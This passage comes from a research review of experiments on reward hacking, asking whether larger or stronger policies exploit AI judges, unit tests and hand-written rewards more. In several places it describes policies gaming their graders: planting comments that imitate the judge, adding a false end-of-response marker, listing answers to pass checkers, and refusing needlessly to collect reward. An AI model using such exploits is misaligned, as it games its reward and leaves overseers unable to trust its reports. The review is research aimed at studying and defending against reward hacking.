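Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy crossed the higher threshold, 0.5, in about half as many steps as the smaller one. Under Wang's preregistered rule, this result counted as an effect of policy size under the strong judge only, but Wang rejects that reading. The threshold lies just above the level at which exploitation settled under this judge, so whether a run crosses it depends largely on chance fluctuations. Three of the smaller policy's four runs never crossed it, and that policy's average of 192 steps comes from a statistical model that allows for such runs. At the threshold of 0.3, the two policies did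 not clearly differ.

Errors in the experiment's grading explain the larger policy's slightly higher plateau. The program that extracted final answers sometimes picked up the wrong number, for example when a solution ended "240 oysters in 2 hours". In a sample of 50 answers from the larger policy that were marked wrong but accepted by the 7-billion-parameter judge, 12 were actually correct, compared with 2 of 50 for the smaller policy. After correcting for these errors, the two plateaus were equal.

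Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy reached the lower fooling threshold about 30% later than the smaller policy, and it fooled the judge to a lesser degree. To test whether this was because the larger policy's mistakes come from harder problems, on which the judge might behave differently, Wang compared the two policies on 324 problems that both always got wrong before training. The difference remained, with fooled fractions late in training of 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the fractions were 0.37 and 0.34.

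However, the first column of results shows that all four judges accepted more of the larger policy's wrong answers before training began, presumably because a better policy makes more plausible mistakes. The fooled fraction, h, subtracts this initial acceptance rate. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, h reaches 0.3 when the judge accepts 49% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, but only at 55% for the larger policy, so part of the larger policy's delay comes from the measure. But the larger policy also makes fewer mistakes. With that judge, answers that were wrong but acceptable to the judge made up roughly 20% of the smaller policy's early training answers and 18% of the larger's.

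The head start also complicates the judge account. All four judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers; for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, it fell from 0.844 to 0.808. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on the policy being judged. If accuracy keeps falling as policies improve, policy capability could increase exploitation even if the judge account is right.

### Exploitation without a stronger policy

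A policy doesn't need to be more capable than its judge to exploit it. In one combination, Wang paired the larger policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which solved 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, but the two judges come from different generations and both ended up accepting nearly everything. The comparison also doesn't test a clearly weaker judge, since the smaller one was about as good at the task as the policy.

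In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the same model is both policy and judge. It writes answers to GSM8K problems, judges them without seeing the correct answers, and is trained with DPO to prefer those it accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Because training also changes the judge, Zhou rescored the answers with the original model, and its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% for one with 14 billion.

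These increases show no steady trend with size, but the policy and judge grow together here, so the comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect. When allowed to reason, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems, a large advantage over the same model answering without reasoning. As a judge, it still accepted most of the wrong answers it had written without reasoning. The false-positive rate was still 72% when the judge was asked to recompute the solution before judging, but fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so its ability to solve a problem was a poor guide to how easily a policy could exploit it as a judge.

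Zhou also derives a limit on exploitation that depends on the policy. Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F of all answers, so acceptance exceeds accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aM,

which can't be more than 1 − a. When Zhou let the models reason, their starting accuracy rose to between 76% and 88%, and the excess fell to about 0.09 to 0.13, from 0.53 to 0.64 with reasoning suppressed. This is the honest-success argument in another form, since a policy that is usually right has few wrong answers to pass off.

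The limit affects comparisons between policies of different sizes. At their starting accuracies, Wang's smaller policy could have an excess of at most 0.67 and the larger one at most 0.39. If the judge accepted every wrong answer from both, the larger policy would still have a smaller excess and so appear to exploit the judge less. The fooled fraction avoids this problem because it counts only wrong answers, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect that the larger policy produces fewer of them.

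### A judge weaker than the policy

The gap account is most worrying when the policy is stronger than its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case with far more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

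The policy's accuracy rose to about 73%, then declined while its reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues track exploitation with the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily during training. The policy had learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

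Wang's policies never learned anything so elaborate. This may be because more capable policies find more powerful exploits, but the judges also differed. Wang's judges answered with a single word, while Flash Lite wrote out an assessment, which a planted comment could influence. The 8-billion-parameter policy of Liu and colleagues also planted text for its judge, including a false end-of-response marker, so this kind of exploit doesn't require a very large policy.

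When Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. This result is consistent with their claim that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". It is equally consistent with the account that exploitation depends on the judge's own accuracy, because the change made the judge a less accurate grader as well as widening the gap between judge and policy. They used the same policy model throughout, so they didn't test a more capable policy against the same judge.

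Changes within a single run are slightly better evidence for the gap account, because the policy improved while the judge stayed the same, and exploitation increased after the policy had overtaken the judge. However, the policy had also received more training by then, and more optimization increases exploitation regardless of the gap.

In the debate runs, a second copy of the policy criticized each solution before the judge voted. The policy reached about 75% accuracy, higher than in the earlier runs, so its lead over the judge was at least as large. Yet the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial accuracy for much longer, so a large gap was not enough to produce rapid exploitation. The gap account could still be defended on the grounds that a judge assisted by a strong critic is no longer a weak overseer. Some of the delay may also reflect slower training, because the learning rate was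 four times lower in the debate runs and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions.

### What a decisive test would need

No experiment has tested the same prompted judge with policies ranging from clearly weaker than the judge to much stronger. Wang's policies were weaker than or about equal to their judges, Kenton and colleagues used only one policy model, and it is unknown whether the three medical policies were weaker or stronger than GPT-4o-mini. Raychev and colleagues came closer with a trained judge, but their largest policy was only twice the judge's size.

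A better test would use at least five or six policies from one family and a task whose answers a program can check. The strict gap account predicts that onset moves steadily earlier as the policies improve, while the judge account predicts no trend once the comparison controls for the judge's accuracy on each policy's starting answers. A manipulation threshold like the one Wang and Huang conjecture would appear as a sudden shift to earlier onset among the strongest policies.

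The task would have to be hard enough for the strongest policy to fail often. On grade-school mathematics, a policy much stronger than Wang's judges would solve nearly everything, so by Zhou's limit it would have almost no room to exploit them. On a harder task, the weakest policies might solve almost nothing, and a judge weaker than the strongest policies might grade no better than chance. The researchers would therefore need problems of mixed difficulty and would have to compare the policies on problems that all of them initially get wrong, as Wang did with two policies.

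## Experiments with reward rules written by hand

Researchers can also write the reward themselves, as a formula for traffic flow, a search for certain words or a set of tests that a program must pass. Like a fixed reward model, such a rule stays the same while the policy trains and only approximates what the researchers want. A learned reward model is wrong wherever its training data was misleading, and nobody knows in advance where that is. Researchers usually build the error into a hand-written rule by leaving something out or giving it the wrong weight, so they can often work out which behavior scores highest. In a simulator, they can calculate the true reward exactly instead of relying on a gold model. But because they also choose how harmful the error is, the share of hand-written rules that larger policies exploit is weak evidence about learned reward models.

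Two studies of this kind varied policy size over a wide range, with opposite results. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models exploited the same rule less than smaller ones did.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks from scratch on four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks and varied the width and depth of the networks. For each task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

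| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
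| Epidemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it dropped sharply at a certain network size while proxy reward jumped, because the larger networks had learned a different kind of behavior. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

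The clearest example is a highway merge. The network controls cars joining a main road from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there, so traffic on the main road never had to slow down. Average speed rose because most of the cars were on the main road, even though the cars on the ramp never completed their commutes.

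A hypothetical example shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road, one is on the ramp, and each has 1,000 meters to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 20 average 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 speed up to 22 meters per second, and average speed rises to 20.9 even with the stopped car counted as zero. Those 19 now take about 45 seconds, but if we count the stopped car as taking 270 seconds, the average commute rises to 57 seconds.

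Policies can exploit a proxy even when it correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each of their trained policies 30 times and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. The correlation was negative only for speed at the merge. It was positive for all the other proxies, including some that the larger networks exploited.

### How far the simulator results go

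In two of the five harmful cases, the harm depends on a debatable choice of true reward, and only the merge is plainly a bad outcome. In the epidemic task, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low and so served health and the economy well. Its true reward fell because that reward also included the political cost of restricting people who saw no sign of danger. In the diabetes task, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't easily afford it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the diabetes task with the roles reversed, so that the proxy puts cost first and the policy sacrifices the patient's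 health. In both of Pan and colleagues' tasks, larger networks pursued the stated goal more effectively at the expense of an omitted one.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether other kinds of capability had the same effect as size. In Riverraid, they used a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training raised both proxy and true reward at first, then lowered true reward. Larger networks did no harm under that proxy, so training time and network size are not interchangeable. In traffic, true reward fell when they rounded the network's acceleration commands less coarsely. In the epidemic, true reward fell slightly when more random testing gave the network better information. Proxy reward stayed about the same in both of these checks, although it should have risen if the better-equipped networks had been optimizing the proxy harder.

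These algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward to guide the policy's updates. The critic always grew along with the policy, so part of the apparent effect of policy size may come from better guidance from a larger critic.

In the version of Riverraid where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting little, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward. They lasted longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points in the game. However, some networks found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they collected the survival reward without flying.

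### Training from scratch

A network trained from scratch starts with random behavior and has to learn everything, including its exploits, so its size can determine which behaviors it learns at all. The networks in the merging task were tiny compared with language models. Pan and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of four units as an example of acceptable behavior on that task. If four units are enough to learn to merge, a larger network has little room to improve at the real task, and the main thing left for it to learn is the exploit.

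It is less clear why the smallest networks didn't find the exploit. Stopping is hardly more complicated than merging, since a network could do it by braking regardless of what it observed. The smaller networks could probably have represented this behavior but may not have learned it in training. The ability to time restrictions ahead of an epidemic seems more like something a very small network would lack.

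Even a small pretrained language model can already refuse a request, repeat a keyword or write a program that handles only the obvious cases, so greater size mainly helps it find exploits that take skill. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect automatic graders and concludes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't benefit from it. The policies in those studies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what much larger policies can exploit.

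### Vision-language models from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image and a question and had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. The models first learned from example answers written by a much larger model, then trained with GRPO on a hand-written reward. The simplest version, the outcome-only reward, detected refusals with a list of stock phrases and scored them by the example's label.

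| Label | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

To measure exploitation, a judge model with 235 billion parameters compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. The *hacking rate* is the share of answers that the judge classed as certain kinds of failure, such as needless refusals and generic replies. The judge also gave scores from 0 to 10 to the answers from before and after reinforcement learning, which show what share became worse. Yao and colleagues also tested an answer-aware reward, which gives credit for using the words of the reference answer. These results exclude ambiguous examples.

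| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answers that became worse, answer-aware reward | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the hacking rate fell by more than half between 2 and 8 billion parameters. It then barely changed, as 19.1% and 18.3% differ by fewer than three answers out of 320. Part of the decline may predate the reinforcement learning, because the hacking rate counts every failure, including any that the model already had. The smallest model may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was the only one whose weights the researchers compressed to four bits each during the supervised stage. That can't explain the drop from 4 to 8 billion parameters, though.

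The rule's reward values may explain why a more capable model would refuse less. If a model thinks an example is risky with probability p and harmless otherwise, refusing has an expected reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and answering has the negative of that, so refusing is the better choice whenever p is above one third. About 36% of the training examples were risky. A weak model that couldn't tell risky examples from harmless ones would do best by refusing everything, for an average reward of 0.12, while a model strong enough to always decide correctly would average 2.04.

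### Why the largest model still got worse

After training with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before, and their average score fell by 0.64 points. The reward rule does not check what an answer says, but it subtracts 0.01 for every word and adds 0.1 for replies of more than five words. A six-word reply to a harmless question therefore scores 1.54, while a careful reply of 100 words scores 0.60.

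GRPO could make this worse for a capable model. In the usual version, which Gupta and Joshi set out, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers make the right decision, their rewards differ mostly because of length, and the division enlarges those differences. A model that decides correctly more often would then spend more of its training learning to be brief. Yao and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for a low hacking rate alongside so many worse answers. A larger model's answers could also decline further, since they were probably better before reinforcement learning.

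Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created failures. At both 2 and 32 billion parameters, failures made up a larger share of the answers whose proxy reward had risen than of all answers. This doesn't prove that the failures were new, because a model that already refused needlessly before training would also have gained reward if it later refused in fewer words.

The answer-aware reward gives up to 3 points for using the reference answer's words, calculated as 3√c, where c is the share of those words that appear in the reply. A reply with a quarter of them earns 1.5 points, more than the difference between answering a harmless question and refusing it, which is now 1.25 points. An empty reply no longer scores well, and the hacking rate fell at every size. Average quality also rose above its level before reinforcement learning, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from the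 smallest model to the largest. These gains show no trend with size, and the largest model still gave worse answers than before to about a quarter of the questions.

Yao and colleagues then added a reward for mentioning objects in the image, which a program checked by matching words. The hacking rate rose by 2.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 3.4 at 4 billion, 2.7 at 8 billion and 2.2 at 32 billion. Naming objects without using them to answer the question takes little skill, which may be why the added reward increased hacking by a similar amount at every size.

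### A reward for one phrase

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot". All other replies scored −1, and long replies lost more points. The reward doesn't depend on whether a request is risky, so a model scores highest by refusing every request with that exact sentence. The team trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO.

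The effect of model size depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%, but the share of harmless questions that got worse answers rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 48.5% and then 45.5% as model size increased, so a researcher who used only DAPO would have concluded that larger models resist exploitation.

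RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one answer out of eight contains the golden sentence and the other seven score −1, RLOO credits the sentence with 6 points and GRPO with about 2.6. A KL penalty of the same strength therefore restrains RLOO less. Yao and colleagues also give this scaling as the reason for GRPO's resistance. They suggest that larger models keep more varied answers under DAPO's limits on each update, but they didn't test this separately.

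RLOO's hacking rate may also be flat because it had reached a ceiling. Refusing a risky request is correct, so a policy that refuses everything has a hacking rate no higher than the share of harmless questions. If that share was about two thirds, the RLOO models were already refusing everything at the smallest size, and a larger model could not have scored worse.

### Repeated sampling against unit tests

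In an earlier study, *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) compared models of different strength without training them. The models wrote short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers checked the programs with each benchmark's original tests, then ran those that passed on a much larger set of tests. A program that passed the first set and failed the second was a false positive. For instance, one model had to return the positive numbers in a list, and its program also turned them into integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

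Across several model families, the share of passing programs that were false positives rose almost linearly as models got weaker. Sampling more programs until one passes can't remove these false positives, so in some cases a weak model with unlimited attempts would still be correct less often than a strong model with one attempt.

This measure differs from a judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of *wrong* outputs that the judge accepts. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Their own simplified model makes the difference visible. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they treat 58% of the HumanEval tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until a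 program passes, the final program is correct on

0.87 / (0.87 + 0.25 × 0.13) ≈ 96% of easy tasks and

0.13 / (0.13 + 0.25 × 0.87) ≈ 37% of hard ones.

Overall, about 28% of the accepted programs are wrong. If 80% of the tasks were easy for a stronger model and everything else stayed the same, only about 15% of its accepted programs would be wrong, even though the tests would still accept a quarter of its wrong programs. The finding is therefore good evidence for the honest-success argument, but it doesn't show that a stronger model's mistakes are easier to catch.

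The relationship also has an exception. As the number of attempts grew, the false-positive rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this, but their simplified model suggests one. In the example with 8 billion parameters, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second, because a task with no accepted program after one attempt is probably hard. A stronger model finishes its easy tasks in even fewer attempts, so its later attempts may go almost entirely to tasks that it can't do.

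In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that the share of rewarded false positives didn't grow as a model trained on the same tests. Zhang trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps with the original MBPP tests as the reward, and an identical one with the larger set of tests. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two models finished within 0.2 points of each other on new problems. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results, but the three sizes are too close together to show an effect of size. Zhang also found that only about 48% of the first model's rewarded false positives were definitely wrong programs. Faults in the larger test sets may therefore have led Stroebl and colleagues to count some correct programs as false positives, although they removed 57 MBPP tasks that showed signs of problems.

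### Two conditions that could reverse the effect of size

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in whether the policy can do the real task, how much a larger policy improves at it, and whether the behavior with the highest proxy reward conflicts with the task.

| Reward | Behavior that scores highest | Does it do the task? | Result with larger or stronger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
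| Average speed at the merge | Keep cars on the ramp | No | Abrupt fall in true reward |
| Survival with little shooting in Riverraid | Fly well, or hold the plane at the start with the bug | Only by flying | Both rewards rose |
| Outcome-only reward | Decide correctly and say little | Partly | Fewer failures, but many worse answers |
| Golden sentence | Refuse everything | No | Depended on the algorithm |
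| Original unit tests | Write any program that passes | Yes, if it is correct | Fewer wrong programs among those that passed |

The honest-success argument applies to the unit tests and the decision to answer or refuse, because honest work can earn the highest reward there. It doesn't apply to the merge, where a network that merges perfectly would still get a higher average speed by stopping.

When a rule's highest-scoring behavior conflicts with the task, larger policies don't necessarily exploit the rule more, because the smallest policy may already find the exploit. A model with 2 billion parameters can easily learn to repeat one sentence, so a larger model has little advantage in the stress test. In the merge task, by contrast, only the larger networks learned to stop. If this explanation is right, larger policies should exploit such a rule more when smaller policies rarely find its highest-scoring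 behavior.

Experiments that vary task difficulty support the first condition. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a logical rule explaining why some trains go east and others west. Their checker tested only whether the output gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass with a genuine rule or by listing the eastbound trains. Across all the models, they found 40 such lists in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more often at puzzles such as Wordle as the puzzles became harder.

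*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause during training. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier programming problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner. This shows that reward from honest solutions holds exploitation back, but a larger policy differs from a small policy with easier problems because it may also be better at carrying out the exploit.

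## Experiments on whether a policy discovers the exploit

Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more common only if the policy already produces it occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies the Price equation to training. Under this equation, a trait that appears in none of the policy's answers has zero covariance with any change in the answers' probabilities, so its average level can't rise, however much reward it would have earned.

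A language model gives every text some probability, so whether a policy discovers an exploit depends in practice on whether the exploit appears among the answers sampled in training. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step samples 76,800 answers. Such a run has a 54% chance of sampling the exploit at least once if the policy writes it once in 100,000 answers on average, and a 7% chance if the policy writes it once in a million.

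Greater capability can therefore make a policy either more or less likely to learn an exploit. A more capable policy may write working exploits that a weaker one almost never produces, which could explain the abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues saw as their networks grew. But it also solves more problems without exploits, and those solutions compete with exploits for reinforcement.

### Exposure

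Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can predict before training which exploit a policy will learn first. An exploit's *propensity* is the share of the starting policy's answers that use it. Its *exposure* is its propensity times the judge's false-positive rate for that exploit, which is the rate at which it earns reward when training begins. Multiplying exposure by 256, the number of answers sampled at each step, gives the expected number of rewarded samples per step that use the exploit.

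If a judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, a policy that uses it in 0.5% of answers has an exposure of 256 × 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.77 rewarded samples per step. A policy that uses it in 2% of answers has an exposure of 3.07. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main experiment was 1.92, so only the second policy would have been at risk.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The exploits were 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy matched any of these patterns. The total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 19.

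Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploits. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This changed a pattern's propensity without changing how the judge scored it, which separates two factors that might otherwise rise together.

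The 36 main experiments used seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. A pattern counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. The three runs without added exploits showed no exploitation.

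The added exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues also tested a smaller share. In six further runs, they added just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited first, while either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. Exposure, recorded before training, correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

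For fixed strings like these, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which policy wrote the string, so policy size can change exposure only by changing how likely the policy is to write it. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, the larger policy's wrong solutions were more plausible, and the judges accepted more of them from the start.

In three of the six two-pattern runs, the first exploit was later replaced by the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. Once the first exploit fills most of the policy's answers, another pattern can gain on it only if it has a higher acceptance rate. Propensity may therefore matter most for onset, while the judge's errors may matter most for the plateau. That would fit Wang's finding that more accurate judges had lower plateaus but no clearly later onset.

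### Rare exploits and long runs

In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the step at which onset occurred was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Their fitted line puts onset at about step 89 for an exposure of 3.07 and, when extended to an exposure of 0.77, at about step 370, after the 300-step runs had ended. The apparent minimum exposure of 1.92 may therefore partly reflect how long they trained. Run length may not be the only reason, because the planted patterns tended to fade when the judge rejected them, and a pattern that fades fast enough is never rewarded the few hundred times that usually preceded onset.

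Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that no exploit is too rare for training to find. In each run, the company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories and secretly rewarded a different word.

| Share of starting answers containing the word | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |
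| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 7.81% | 11 |

Use of the rarest word stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. A 25-fold increase in word frequency, from 0.31% to 7.81%, shortened the wait only about fourfold, less than if the wait were inversely proportional to exposure. A word is also an easy exploit, since any policy can write it and it is rewarded every time it appears.

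Capability matters more when the policy has to work something out to exploit the loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gave policies a prompt that leaked the answer, then disguised the leak as a calculation, for example by writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. Policies took longer to exploit the leak when the calculation was more complex, but they eventually reached nearly full reward in every version. Differences in capability could likewise affect when exploitation starts but not the level it eventually reaches. In a short training run, it would then look as if only some policies exploit the loophole.

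How soon exploits become common during training depends on more than how often the policy exploits beforehand. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which Qwen3 policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters solved programming problems with loopholes in the grading. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. Policies that exploited more often before training sometimes reached onset later. Sampling more answers per problem could make onset earlier, presumably because it made a rare exploit more likely to appear.

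Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks each problem's chances of a correct answer, an exploit or something else. They used runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter policy to learn how each batch of answers changes those chances. Given the larger policy's starting chances, the simulator predicted that policy's median onset of exploitation with an average error of 11% across eight training setups. Exploitation therefore seems to spread in much the same way at both sizes, after allowing for any difference in starting chances. This supports the view of Korbak and colleagues that size acts mainly through the prior, though it doesn't show which of the two policies exploits sooner.

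### Honest success and hard problems

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. They trained against four of the judges on a hard set, of which the original policy solved 17%, and an easy set, of which it solved 76%. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation on the hard set alone and none on the easy set alone. On easy problems, the policy did not learn to exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

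Much of the explanation lies in how GRPO scales rewards within each group, here of eight answers. Each answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts a share q of them, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer's *advantage*, the scaled reward that sets how strongly training reinforces it, is

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

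If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

Exploits that the judge rejects count against the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability F, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

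(F − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. For a pattern accepted 60% of the time, the expression equals 1.0 on the hard problems and −0.1 on the easy ones. Training would therefore spread the pattern on hard problems and slowly remove it on easy ones, even though it earns the same reward on both. Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by this expression, and the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (AUC of 0.993 against 0.974). The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference between them.

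Lyu and colleagues trained only one size of policy, so applying this to policy size is an inference. But the formula depends only on how many answers pass. If a smaller policy passed 20% of the time on some problems and a larger one passed 65% of the time on the same problems, training would reinforce an exploit in the smaller policy but discourage it in the larger one, even if both had the same propensity to use it.

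Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically for pass-or-fail rewards. In their analysis, accepted exploits influence the policy in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, and honest success reduces that share. However, the same parameters produce all answers, so an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also make exploits more or less likely relative to correct answers. Honest success therefore makes exploits less likely to spread but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

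High capability may even help a policy discover an exploit whose reward is added to the task reward. Prime Intellect tested this by combining a secret bonus for the word "silver" with a visible score for following writing instructions. When the model could gradually improve its visible score, half its answers contained the word after 58 steps in one setup and 77 in another. This took only 38 steps when the visible score was almost impossible to earn, and 47 or 51 when the model earned a perfect visible score from the start. With a perfect visible score, only the bonus made one answer's reward differ from another's. A highly capable policy on an easy task would be in the same position. In the one comparison of model sizes without extra instructions in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model took 66 steps and the 1-billion-parameter model took 64, which is no real difference.

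### Coding models of different sizes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) compared policy sizes directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models on competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test set, and the test setup had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The gold reward came from a complete test set. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests.

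| Policy parameters | Hack rate at the end of training | Grader-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Beigi and colleagues also included a 32-billion-parameter model, but they give no hack rate for it. They describe the results as a threshold-like pattern, with exploitation appearing between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

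Three points are too few to establish a threshold, and these three fit a steady rise with the logarithm of model size just as well. The hack rate rises by 0.40 over the about 2.2 doublings from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, or 0.18 per doubling, and by 0.17 over the next doubling.

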